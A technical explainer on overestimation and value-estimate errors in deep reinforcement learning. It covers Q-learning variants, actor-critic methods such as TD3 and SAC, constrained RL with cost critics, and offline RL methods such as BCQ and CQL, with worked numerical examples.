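Inverse double Q-learning reduces overestimation but takes its values from the network it is updating, so it lacks the delay that a target network provides. It still cut the rate almost in half, which suggests that overestimation causes much of the instability. Taking the values from the target network helped even more.

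With plain Q-learning targets, soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs with one-step returns but only 21% with ten-step returns. Longer returns help because the learner takes a maximum less often. In the chain of noisy states, ten-step returns take one only once every ten states, so the error levels off at about 16 instead of 154. This matters most in long tasks, where one-step updates pass an error through many estimates before it reaches the early states. Longer returns also include later actions chosen by old policies, and the divergence experiments did not correct for them.

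Stronger prioritisation made the estimates less stable. Soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% of runs with plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning. Off-policy data therefore still causes instability after the other fixes are applied.

With plain Q-learning, the rate was higher for large networks (67%) than for small ones (53%). Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought large networks would behave more like tables, with less unwanted sharing between states. With double Q-learning, network size made little difference.

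Settings with unrealistic values generally had lower scores, but some Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks had more unrealistic values and also the best scores. The best setting used plain Q-learning targets, the least stable of the four target types, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. These results are from early training, and DQN agents often train for ten times as many frames.

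### Q-learning without a buffer or a target network

*Rainbow* (2017) combined six extensions of DQN, including double Q-learning, prioritised replay and multi-step returns, and beat the previous best results on Atari. More recently, *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) instead removed both the large replay buffer and the target network.

PQN (parallelised Q-network) plays many copies of a game at once. The copies are in different situations, so their latest frames form a varied batch without a replay buffer. PQN plays each copy for a short stretch, uses the data to compute λ-returns and update the network, then discards it.

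PQN learns from fresh data but is still off-policy, because its targets leave out the agent's exploration. At the start of training every action is random, so PQN estimates the value of acting greedily from data in which greedy actions occur only by chance.

PQN relies on *layer normalisation* for stability. This operation rescales the outputs of a hidden layer so that they have a mean of zero and about the same overall size for every input. To see why size matters, take a single parameter w and a transition from a state with feature φ to one with feature φ'. Without rewards, the update is

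$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma\,\phi\,\phi' - \phi^2)\,w$$

The bracket is 0.8 in the two-state example (φ = 1, φ' = 2, γ = 0.9), and it is at most γ²φ'²/4 for any φ. If normalisation keeps every feature between −1 and 1, this limit is 0.9²/4, or about 0.20, for any mixture of data. A penalty on w slightly stronger than the limit makes w shrink.

Gallici and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks. With layer normalisation and a penalty, temporal-difference learning converges even on off-policy data, provided the normalised layer exceeds some finite width, but the values it converges to may still be wrong. On Baird's counterexample, most of the improvement came from normalisation, and the penalty helped little by itself. In all their other tests, normalisation was enough without a penalty.

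On a set of ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in one hour instead of two and a half. On the full set of 57 games, it matched Rainbow's median score about 50 times faster, though it needed somewhat more frames. It reached human level on 40 games and did worst on games that require a lot of exploration. Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions left the final score the same but made training take six times as long.

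PQN can learn from a single copy of the environment but benefits from many, so it suits simulators better than real robots. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) changes the part of PQN's network that processes Atari images.

### Changing how the network represents values

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) argues for another recent approach, which is to train the network by classification. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible values, and its estimate is their average, weighted by those probabilities. If the list contains 10 and 20, for example, a target of 13 becomes 70% on 10 and 30% on 20. The network learns to match these percentages instead of minimising a squared error. A network whose list ends at 100 can't produce an estimate above 100, so it can't soft-diverge in the Atari experiments, but it can still overestimate, for example by rating a worthless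 state at 90.

*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. Actions in the same state often have similar values, but DQN's output layer has to learn each one separately. The paper adds a final step that multiplies the mean of the network's outputs by a constant k and adds the result to each output. With k = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and become values of 7 and 5. The difference between the actions stays the same, but the network can represent large values with small outputs, and learning about one action also changes the values of the others. This improved DQN's overall score across 57 Atari games and greatly reduced its overestimation, without adding any parameters.

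### Spending more compute on the same data

An agent can also learn more from each transition by making more updates per environment step. This number, called the *updates-to-data ratio*, is one quarter for DQN on Atari. Raising it reduces the data needed but requires more compute and makes the buffer's transitions more outdated relative to the current policy.

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) finds that, despite these methods' reputation for instability, an agent with less data needs more compute to reach a given score, and the increase is predictable from smaller experiments. The tests covered SAC and two other off-policy algorithms on simulated control tasks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) builds on this by examining how engineers should split compute between extra updates and a larger network.

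More updates don't always help. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the ratio for their 2025 algorithm from one eighth to one quarter, its scores fell. They suggest that with fewer updates, the agent is less likely to overfit to old transitions, and the data in the buffer changes more slowly.

### Checking values against returns

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues tracked DQN's progress with two curves, the average score and the average value the network predicted for a fixed set of game states. Both curves rose in the two games they plotted. But a rising value curve can also mean that overestimation is getting worse. In Wizard of Wor, the predicted values rose rapidly while the agent's play got worse.

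A small training error doesn't rule out overestimation either. The temporal-difference error measures whether the estimates are consistent with one another, and inflated estimates can be consistent with inflated targets.

The reliable way to check the predictions is to run the policy and compare them with the returns it earns. In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues did this by averaging DQN's predictions over 125,000 steps of play and comparing them with the actual discounted returns. The comparison is fair only if the returns use the same discounting and reward clipping as training. Even an accurate prediction then covers only the clipped rewards, so it may be a poor guide to the game's real score.

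Test scores can be too high for the same reason as value estimates. In the experiments without replay or a target network, Mnih and colleagues tested each agent 40 times during training and reported its highest average score. The highest of 40 noisy averages is probably partly due to luck, like the highest of ten action values. Engineers can avoid this bias by choosing the best version of an agent on one set of episodes and measuring its score on a fresh set.

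## Critics in actor-critic methods

DQN's network has one output for each possible action, and DQN picks the action with the highest output. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) that a robot arm with seven joints would need 3⁷ = 2,187 outputs even if each joint had only three settings. Most tasks need finer control than that. Actor-critic methods avoid comparing every action because the actor produces the action directly.

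The actors in DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn to choose actions with high critic estimates, so they also move towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. A2C and PPO are less exposed to this because their critic only helps to evaluate actions that the agent has already taken.

### The critic as a baseline

In A2C and PPO, the critic supplies the average that the policy gradient compares each return with:

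$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,(G - V_w(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big]$$

G is the return that followed the action. To see how subtracting V reduces the noise, suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, for returns of 101 and 99, and one parameter sets the log-odds of going left. The gradient of log π is then 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Without a critic, the updates are +50.5 after going left and −49.5 after going right, so it takes many samples to estimate their average, +0.5. Subtracting V, which is 100 here, makes every update +0.5.

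A bad baseline adds noise but no bias. With a baseline of 60, the updates are +20.5 and −19.5, which still average +0.5. This holds for any baseline b(s) that doesn't depend on the action:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the baseline's average contribution is zero.

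A2C and PPO don't usually wait for complete returns. They estimate the advantage partly by bootstrapping, in the simplest case as r + γV(s') − V(s). V(s) is still only a baseline, but V(s') depends on the action because different actions lead to different states, so an error in V(s') does bias the gradient.

In the five-square corridor, the coin-flipping agent's correct values for squares 1 to 3 are 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. Suppose the critic wrongly gives square 1 a value of 1. In square 2, moving up then has an estimated advantage of 0.9 · 1 − 0.38 = 0.52, while moving down has 0.22. The update favours moving up, away from the reward. An error in square 2's own value would shift both advantages equally and cancel out on average.

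Multi-step returns reduce this bias because they discount the critic's estimate more heavily, and complete returns eliminate it. Fresh data also helps, because an agent that moves up more often visits square 1 more often, so its next batches contain the returns that show that the estimate is wrong.

### The actor that climbs the critic

DDPG's actor μ produces one action per state, such as a set of joint torques. Its gradient is

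$$g \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{buffer}}\Big[\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate at the actor's current action. The second is the rate at which that action changes with the actor's parameters. If slightly more torque would raise the estimate, the update increases the torque. No reward or return appears in this gradient, so the actor learns about rewards only through the critic.

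The critic trains on transitions from a replay buffer, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{w'}\big(s', \mu_{\theta'}(s')\big)$$

The critic's target uses the actor's choice of next action, regardless of what the agent did next. The actor and critic each have a target copy, whose parameters move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current ones at each update. With τ = 0.005, a copy takes about 138 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed set of parameters. The agent explores by adding noise to the actor's output. The critic's target leaves this noise out, so the critic estimates values for an agent that no longer explores, as Q-learning does in the cliff example.

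Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG on more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings. It often learned good policies, and some outperformed a planner with full access to the simulator's physics. In a racing game, it learned to complete a lap in some runs but learned nothing sensible in others. The critic's estimates were accurate on simple tasks and less accurate on harder ones.

Those errors matter because the actor tends to favor actions whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose an action is a single number a between −1 and 1 with a true value of −a², so the best action is 0. The critic's estimate is −a² + 0.4a. Its error, 0.4a, averages zero over all actions and is zero at the best one. But the estimate is highest at a = 0.2, so the actor moves there. The critic gives that action a value of 0.04, but its true value is −0.04. If the error had the opposite sign, the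 actor would move to −0.2 and the critic would overestimate its value by the same amount.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version. They compared the actor's real update, which follows the critic, with an ideal update that follows the true values. For small enough steps of equal size:

- The critic rates the real update at least as highly as the ideal one, because the real update follows the critic's own slope.
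- The ideal update is truly at least as good as the real one.
- The proof assumes that the critic doesn't underrate the ideal update on average.

Together, these mean that the critic's estimate of the updated actor's value is at least as high as the true value. One update may add very little error, but the critic's next targets include the overestimated action values, and the actor then trains on the critic fitted to those targets.

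An agent that collects its own data can usually correct these mistakes by trying the overrated actions, unless something changes those actions before the robot carries them out. Suppose a safety filter caps speed at 1 and the buffer records the executed speeds. The critic then has no data on speeds above 1 to correct its estimates there. If those estimates rise with speed, training can keep pushing the actor to propose higher speeds.

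### How TD3 reduces overestimation

Fujimoto and colleagues measured DDPG's overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking tasks. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high. Double DQN's remedy, adapted to an actor and critic, left a similar overestimation, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks therefore stay too much alike. Two separately trained actor-critic pairs did better but still overestimated. (DDPG is now mainly a baseline, so these measurements are most useful as an explanation of why its successors have two critics.)

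TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) keeps DDPG's actor gradient but changes the critic's target to

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{w_i'}\big(s', \mu_{\theta'}(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

Some actor-critic methods train two critics, both on the lower of their two estimates. If each estimate is right on average, with an independent error of standard deviation 1, the lower one averages 0.56 too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this bias to overestimation because the actor learns to choose overrated actions and avoid underrated ones. However, low estimates can spread to earlier states through the targets. Taking the minimum also favours states on which the critics agree.

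**Delayed actor updates.** TD3 updates the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates. Fujimoto and colleagues based this choice on an experiment on Hopper. With a fixed actor, the value estimates converged at every target-network speed they tried, even when the target network did not lag behind the critic. When the actor was also learning, fast target networks made the estimates diverge. The instability therefore came from the actor and critic training on each other's errors, and updating the actor less often gives the critic time to correct its errors first.

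**Smoothed targets.** The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.2 and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. It stops a narrow error in the critic from dominating the target. Suppose the critic rates every action at 1, except for a false peak of 5 that extends 0.05 on either side of the actor's choice. The noisy action lands on the peak only about 20% of the time, so the average target falls from 5 to 1.8, ignoring the reward and discounting.

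Smoothing also trains the critic as if later actions will contain small random errors. Like Expected Sarsa, it gives higher values to actions that still work when the agent carries them out slightly wrong. But it covers only errors of the chosen size, and a jammed motor or a human override can change an action by much more.

TD3 matched or beat the other algorithms Fujimoto and colleagues tested on seven simulated tasks, with a million steps per run and ten runs per task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, its best average score was 4,372, compared with 1,083 for PPO and 889 for a retuned DDPG. They also removed the changes one at a time and averaged the scores from the last ten tests of each run:

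| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower of two estimates | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without smoothed targets | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Using the lower estimate mattered most on three of the four tasks, but TD3 did slightly better without it on HalfCheetah.

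### SAC and its bonus for randomness

DDPG and TD3 add exploration noise from outside. SAC's actor is random itself, and SAC rewards it for staying that way. The objective adds the policy's *entropy* H, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, to the reward at every step:

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\,\big]$$

The *temperature* α sets how strongly the actor is rewarded for randomness. If the actor could represent any probability distribution, the best one for a given critic would choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). With two actions whose Q-values are 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 0.2. As α approaches zero, the actor becomes greedy.

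The critic's target includes the bonus, written as the negative log-probability of the next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{w_i'}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a'|s')\Big], \qquad a' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|s')$$

To train the actor, SAC writes each action as a function of the state and a random number ξ, a = f_θ(s, ξ), and follows

$$g = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{buffer},\,\xi}\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{w_i}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\Big]$$

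The actor still maximizes the critic's value estimate, but the entropy term keeps it from putting all its probability on one narrow peak in that estimate. If several actions have equally high estimated values, the actor keeps trying all of them, which also gives the critic more varied data.

The first version of SAC, in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), outperformed DDPG and PPO but was sensitive to α. Multiplying every reward by five affects the policy in the same way as dividing α by five, so each task needed its own setting. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) adjusts α automatically, raising it when the actor is more predictable than a chosen target and lowering it when the actor is too random. The paper reports better results than TD3 and describes training a real four-legged robot and a robotic hand. In the TD3 paper's tests, an earlier SAC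 scored 2,347 on HalfCheetah against TD3's 9,637, so rankings of these algorithms depend heavily on versions and settings.

Haarnoja and colleagues also proved that an idealised form of SAC converges to the best policy the actor can represent. The proof assumes exact updates, a table of values and finitely many actions, so it doesn't cover the neural networks in the actual algorithm.

Q values can be compared with returns only if the returns include the same entropy bonuses. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.2 and an entropy of 1 at every step, future bonuses add 0.2 · 0.99 / 0.01 = 19.8 to every Q value, so even a perfect critic would appear to overestimate plain returns by a large amount. The Q values also describe the random actor. If engineers switch the randomness off after training, the robot follows a slightly different policy from the one the critic evaluated.

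### Robot control after PPO

Despite these results, PPO remained the standard choice for training robots in simulation before moving the policy to hardware. It is stable and easy to tune. It discards old data, but this matters little when thousands of simulated robots can easily produce more. Popular software often supported only PPO. Off-policy methods were slow because they needed many updates to fit a critic to varied old data. Each update could also pass on errors from the previous one.

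PPO's advantage was greatest for four-legged robots and simple grippers. Humanoids and robotic hands have many more joints, so a batch from the current policy covers a much smaller share of their possible movements, and simulating their contacts takes longer.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* describes FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of SAC and TD3 for training with thousands of parallel simulations. On one consumer graphics card, both trained simulated humanoids to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes, despite random pushes and varied friction and mass. PPO trained much more slowly with the same rewards and did poorly when the pushes came every one to three seconds. FastSAC policies also controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which performed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

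The recipe drops one of TD3's main ideas, taking the lower of the two critics' estimates, and averages them instead. Averaging worked better, which is consistent with earlier evidence that taking the minimum does harm when combined with layer normalisation. A fixed amount of pessimism may be unnecessary when something else keeps the estimates under control.

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went further in the same direction. It used networks with 2.5 million parameters, about five to twelve times larger than usual, but made only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. Each update uses a batch of 2,048, so each transition is sampled about four times on average. The buffer holds ten million transitions. At this rate, the oldest data in a full buffer is about 19,500 updates out of date, compared with 250,000 for DQN's much smaller buffer.

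Large critics are usually less stable, so FlashSAC limits how far their outputs and updates can grow:

- After each update, it rescales every weight vector to length 1.
- It normalises the features inside the network, so an unfamiliar input can't produce arbitrarily large ones before the final layer.
- It trains the critic by classification over a fixed range of values and scales the rewards to fit that range, which makes the updates less sensitive to noisy targets.

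Kim and colleagues tested FlashSAC on more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators. On 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, it did about as well as PPO or slightly better. On ten tasks with humanoids and robotic hands, it was clearly better, although PPO had four times as much data and about three times as much computing time. For a real Unitree G1 to walk stably on flat ground, FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training in simulation and PPO needed about three hours. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC needed about 4 hours and PPO about 20.

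They attribute the difference partly to coverage. After FlashSAC trained on a robotic hand, its buffer contained a much wider range of object positions and finger movements than a million new steps from its final policy. This fits the explanation, but the comparison didn't include PPO's training data, so it doesn't show how much coverage PPO had.

The two projects also got different results when they varied the number of updates per simulation step. More updates usually made training faster in the 15-minute recipe, while FlashSAC learned faster with fewer. Their networks and batches differ, so both results can be right. Kim and colleagues found that the sizes of weights, features and gradients stayed bounded as they added each stabilising component. This shows that training was stable, but not whether the critic's values matched the returns.

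### A second critic for costs

Engineers often want to limit harm separately from reward. In *constrained* reinforcement learning, each step has a reward and a cost, where the cost might be 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. A second critic, Q_c, estimates future cost the same way the ordinary critic, Q_r, estimates future reward.

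The usual *primal-dual* method combines them with a penalty weight λ:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_c(s,a) - d)\,\big]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. If the estimated cost is above d, λ rises and the actor puts more weight on avoiding cost. If the estimate is below d, λ falls, eventually to zero.

An actor that prefers actions with low estimated cost also favors actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true expected cost of 10, the limit is 9, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The actor chooses the action with the lowest estimate, which averages 8.46. This is below the limit, even though every action's true expected cost is above it. The update then reduces the penalty when it should increase it.

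Misestimating costs is in one respect worse than overestimating rewards. A uniform error in the reward estimates doesn't change the policy. But the update for λ compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move λ in the wrong direction, as Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

In tests of a constrained version of SAC on two example tasks, the critic's cost estimates were far below the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The policy often broke the cost limit.

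Their correction, part of an algorithm called CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), trains several cost critics and replaces the estimate with a cautious upper bound:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^E) + k \cdot \text{standard deviation}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^E)$$

If four critics estimate a cost of 7, 8, 9 and 10, their mean is 8.5, which is within a limit of 9. Adding k = 0.5 standard deviations, the usual setting in the CAL experiments, gives a bound of 9.06, which exceeds the limit. The actor therefore avoids actions with uncertain costs as well as actions with high ones. Without this margin, CAL broke the limits far more often, and on two tasks it never settled on a policy that met them.

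CAL also makes the penalty react faster. Instead of λ, the actor's update uses

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda - c\,(d - Q_c^{\text{UCB}})\big\}$$

With λ = 2 and c = 10, an estimate of 9.3 raises the penalty weight to 5 at once, and an estimate of 8.9 lowers it to 1. This reduces the swings between too much caution and too little. As the policy stabilizes, the critics train on more data from the same region and their estimates move closer together, so the safety margin shrinks.

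However, the margin depends on how much the critics disagree. They train on the same data, and if they all underestimate the same danger, their standard deviation is small and the bound is too low. CAL's upper bound was meant to overestimate the cost early in training, but it didn't on a navigation task where costs were rare.

### Comparison with on-policy methods

Most constrained methods are on-policy, so the policy that the update keeps within the limit also collects the next batch. An off-policy agent can explore with a different policy, so its final policy may meet the limit even though the exploration policy broke it during training.

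On-policy learning doesn't remove the bias in the cost critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' estimates in two standard on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low across several tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that off-policy data makes the problem worse because the critic's errors are larger to begin with. In their benchmarks, however, none of the five on-policy methods met the cost limits on every task, even with five million steps each, and CAL earned comparable rewards with far less data.

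CAL also set bids on a real advertising platform for advertisers who each required a minimum return on their spending. The platform kept the bidding policy fixed for a week at a time and recorded 51.2 million bids per week. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was the lowest of the three methods tested but still high, at 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for CUP, an on-policy method, and 23.1% for a constrained SAC without the cautious estimate. CAL also generated more than twice as much payment as CUP. The test favours off-policy methods, because CUP normally relies on fresh data and here had to learn from stored records.

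Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, compared methods on simulated driving. They trained each method for 512,000 steps and then tested it on 2,000 episodes per scenario. The last column is the total number of collisions and off-road events during training across all three scenarios, excluding the first 5,120 steps of each.

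| Method | Overtaking collisions | Intersection collisions | T-junction collisions | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 331 | 183 | 195 | 14,179 |
| Constrained SAC | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

The on-policy method did worst in every column. But all methods had the same amount of data, and on-policy methods usually need more. The result therefore shows that off-policy methods learned to avoid collisions sooner, not that they would remain safer after longer training. Li and colleagues also trained each method only once per scenario, so the small differences are uncertain.

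A policy that causes few collisions can still be poor. In overtaking, ORAC had the fewest collisions but ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q, the method Li and colleagues propose, never ran out of time.

ORAC and COX-Q used the same kind of critic in this test, so the difference between them comes from exploration. ORAC explores actions that might have high reward and low cost, without limiting the cost of trying them. COX-Q chooses a direction that should improve reward without raising cost, then limits the step size. If the estimated cost is 7, the limit is 9 and a full step would add 4, COX-Q takes half a step. In the driving test, this method cut unsafe events during training by more than half.

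Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on each step is only as reliable as the cost critic, so exploration can be unsafe early in training, when the critic has learned little. On navigation tasks with rare costs, their critic underestimated costs at first, and the agent broke the limit in both training and tests. They concluded that on such tasks this underestimation was a bigger obstacle than the exploration method.

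Even a correct critic would limit only the average cost across episodes. In the driving test, each unsafe event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows one event per 1,000 episodes if we ignore discounting. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and left the road twice in 2,000 episodes, about seven times the allowed rate.

Adding a fixed safety margin to every cost estimate isn't a reliable fix. When Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15, the policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. Their own method, MICE, keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It raises this extra cost when the critic's estimates are below the costs measured in recent episodes and lowers it when the estimates are above them. This brought the estimates close to the true costs and greatly reduced violations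 during training. However, the memory is empty until the agent has entered some unsafe states. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing records for driving, where entering those states would be too dangerous.

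## Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline agent can't correct its value estimates by trying the actions it overrates, so most offline methods keep it close to the actions in its data.

### One unseen action

Suppose a hospital has records of a two-day treatment. On the second day, half the patients received 1 unit of a drug and half received 2 units, with outcomes worth 1 and 2 points. Nobody received 5 units, which would be worth −10. If a Q-learning agent can choose any of the three doses, its estimates go wrong as follows:

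1. To value a first-day treatment, the learner needs the highest value available on the second day, so it compares all three doses.
2. The records contain no outcome for 5 units, so the network guesses. If its estimates follow a straight line through the recorded outcomes, the guess is 5 points.
3. The maximum picks this guess because it is the highest. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the first day, the target is 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8.
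4. No record shows a patient who received 5 units, so no update lowers the guess. The line fits both recorded outcomes perfectly, so the training error gives no warning.

The finished policy gives patients 5 units. The estimated values of the first-day treatments are also too high, even though the records show exactly what followed them. Adding records of another million patients who received 1 or 2 units wouldn't help.

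Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). They point out that it can also affect actions in the data. If outcomes are random and only one patient received a treatment, a lucky recovery makes that treatment look reliable. The network also fits common records most closely, so its estimates can be poor for rare actions that the new policy chooses.

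### Same data, worse agent

To measure the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues trained pairs of DDPG agents on simulated walking robots. In each pair, one agent controlled the robot for a million steps, while the other trained at the same time on the same stored steps but never controlled the robot. On the Hopper task, the second agent did much worse in all five trials, and its value estimates were unstable, unlike the first agent's.

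Better data didn't solve the problem. A new agent also did badly when trained on a million steps from a training run with a lot of random exploration. When the data came from a trained expert, the new agent soon chose actions the expert would never take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its records don't show how bad mistakes are. DDPG did learn from random actions on two very small tasks, a pendulum and a two-joint arm, where 5,000 steps were enough to cover most of what could happen.

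### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) looked for the cause with a similar design in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An active Double DQN agent plays an Atari game for 200 million steps. A passive agent with different starting parameters trains on the same batches in the same order, but its choices don't affect the data.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but not to the alternatives. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions.

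Bootstrapping made this worse but wasn't the main cause. When the researchers trained the passive agent on the same targets as the active agent, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned to play well in only the easiest games.

In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it partway through, and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on the data it generated. The copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, but its play quickly collapsed. The same happened when the copy learned only to predict complete returns, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum, even though its prediction error on the data fell as it should.

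This probably happens because a fixed policy rarely takes any action except its preferred one. Suppose that action is worth 10 and an alternative is worth 9.5. As training improves the network's estimate for the preferred action, its estimate for the alternative drifts because the two estimates share parameters. If the alternative's estimate rises by 0.6, the copy switches to that worse action, and after a few such switches it reaches states that the data doesn't contain. Unlike the deadly triad, this failure doesn't require bootstrapping.

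The gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. More random moves by the active agent also helped, because the data then included more of the alternatives. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

Variety in the data also matters. Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trained strong Atari agents offline, but from a DQN's entire training history instead of its latest million steps. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the standard algorithms, when trained on data from a single policy, did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

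### Staying near the data

One remedy is to restrict the maximum to actions that the data contains for that state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b:\,(s',b)\in \text{data}} Q(s',b)$$

In the hospital example, this rules out 5 units and gives the correct target of 1.8. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the environment is deterministic, the data consists of complete episodes and the values are stored in a table, this update finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, and it can be better because it can combine the start of one episode with the end of another. The guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the update would overvalue a bet that nearly always loses if the only recorded result were a win.

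With continuous actions, hardly any action appears twice, so BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) trains a network to imitate the data. This network generates ten likely actions, another network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every test, including one with an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. However, BCQ loses its protection if the imitating network generates actions unlike those in the data. On expert data, allowing larger adjustments lowered performance and made the values less stable.

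Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect by adding one term to TD3's actor. Their TD3+BC (TD3 with behaviour cloning) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average } |Q|}$$

Suppose the critic in the hospital example wrongly assigns each dose a value equal to its number of units. The average value in the data is 1.5, so λ is about 1.67. The best dose is then 1.5 + λ/2, or about 2.3 units, which is slightly outside the data but far below 5.

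The cloning term weights good and bad recorded actions equally and pulls the actor towards their average, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows. If doctors gave half their patients no drug and the other half 4 units, the term would favour 2 units, a dose nobody received. The method's main advantage is its simplicity. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the method as the de facto standard baseline.

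### Penalising unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the critic instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual squared error. In its most common form, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

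The first term in the large brackets is close to the highest action value in the state, so minimising it lowers the values of whichever actions look best. The second term raises the values only of actions in the data, so the values of unseen actions are lowered with no offsetting increase.

With α = 1 and a separate table entry for each dose, the value of 5 units keeps falling because the dataset has no record of that dose to raise it. The values of 1 and 2 units settle at about 1.25 and 1.75. The learner ranks these two doses correctly, but the gap between their values is half its true size.

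The penalty lowers the estimated value of a good action more when that action is rare in the data. If only one patient in ten had received 2 units, the same penalty would put the estimate at about 0.23 for that dose and 1.20 for the other, and the learner would prefer the worse dose. A lower α avoids this but gives less protection against unseen actions.

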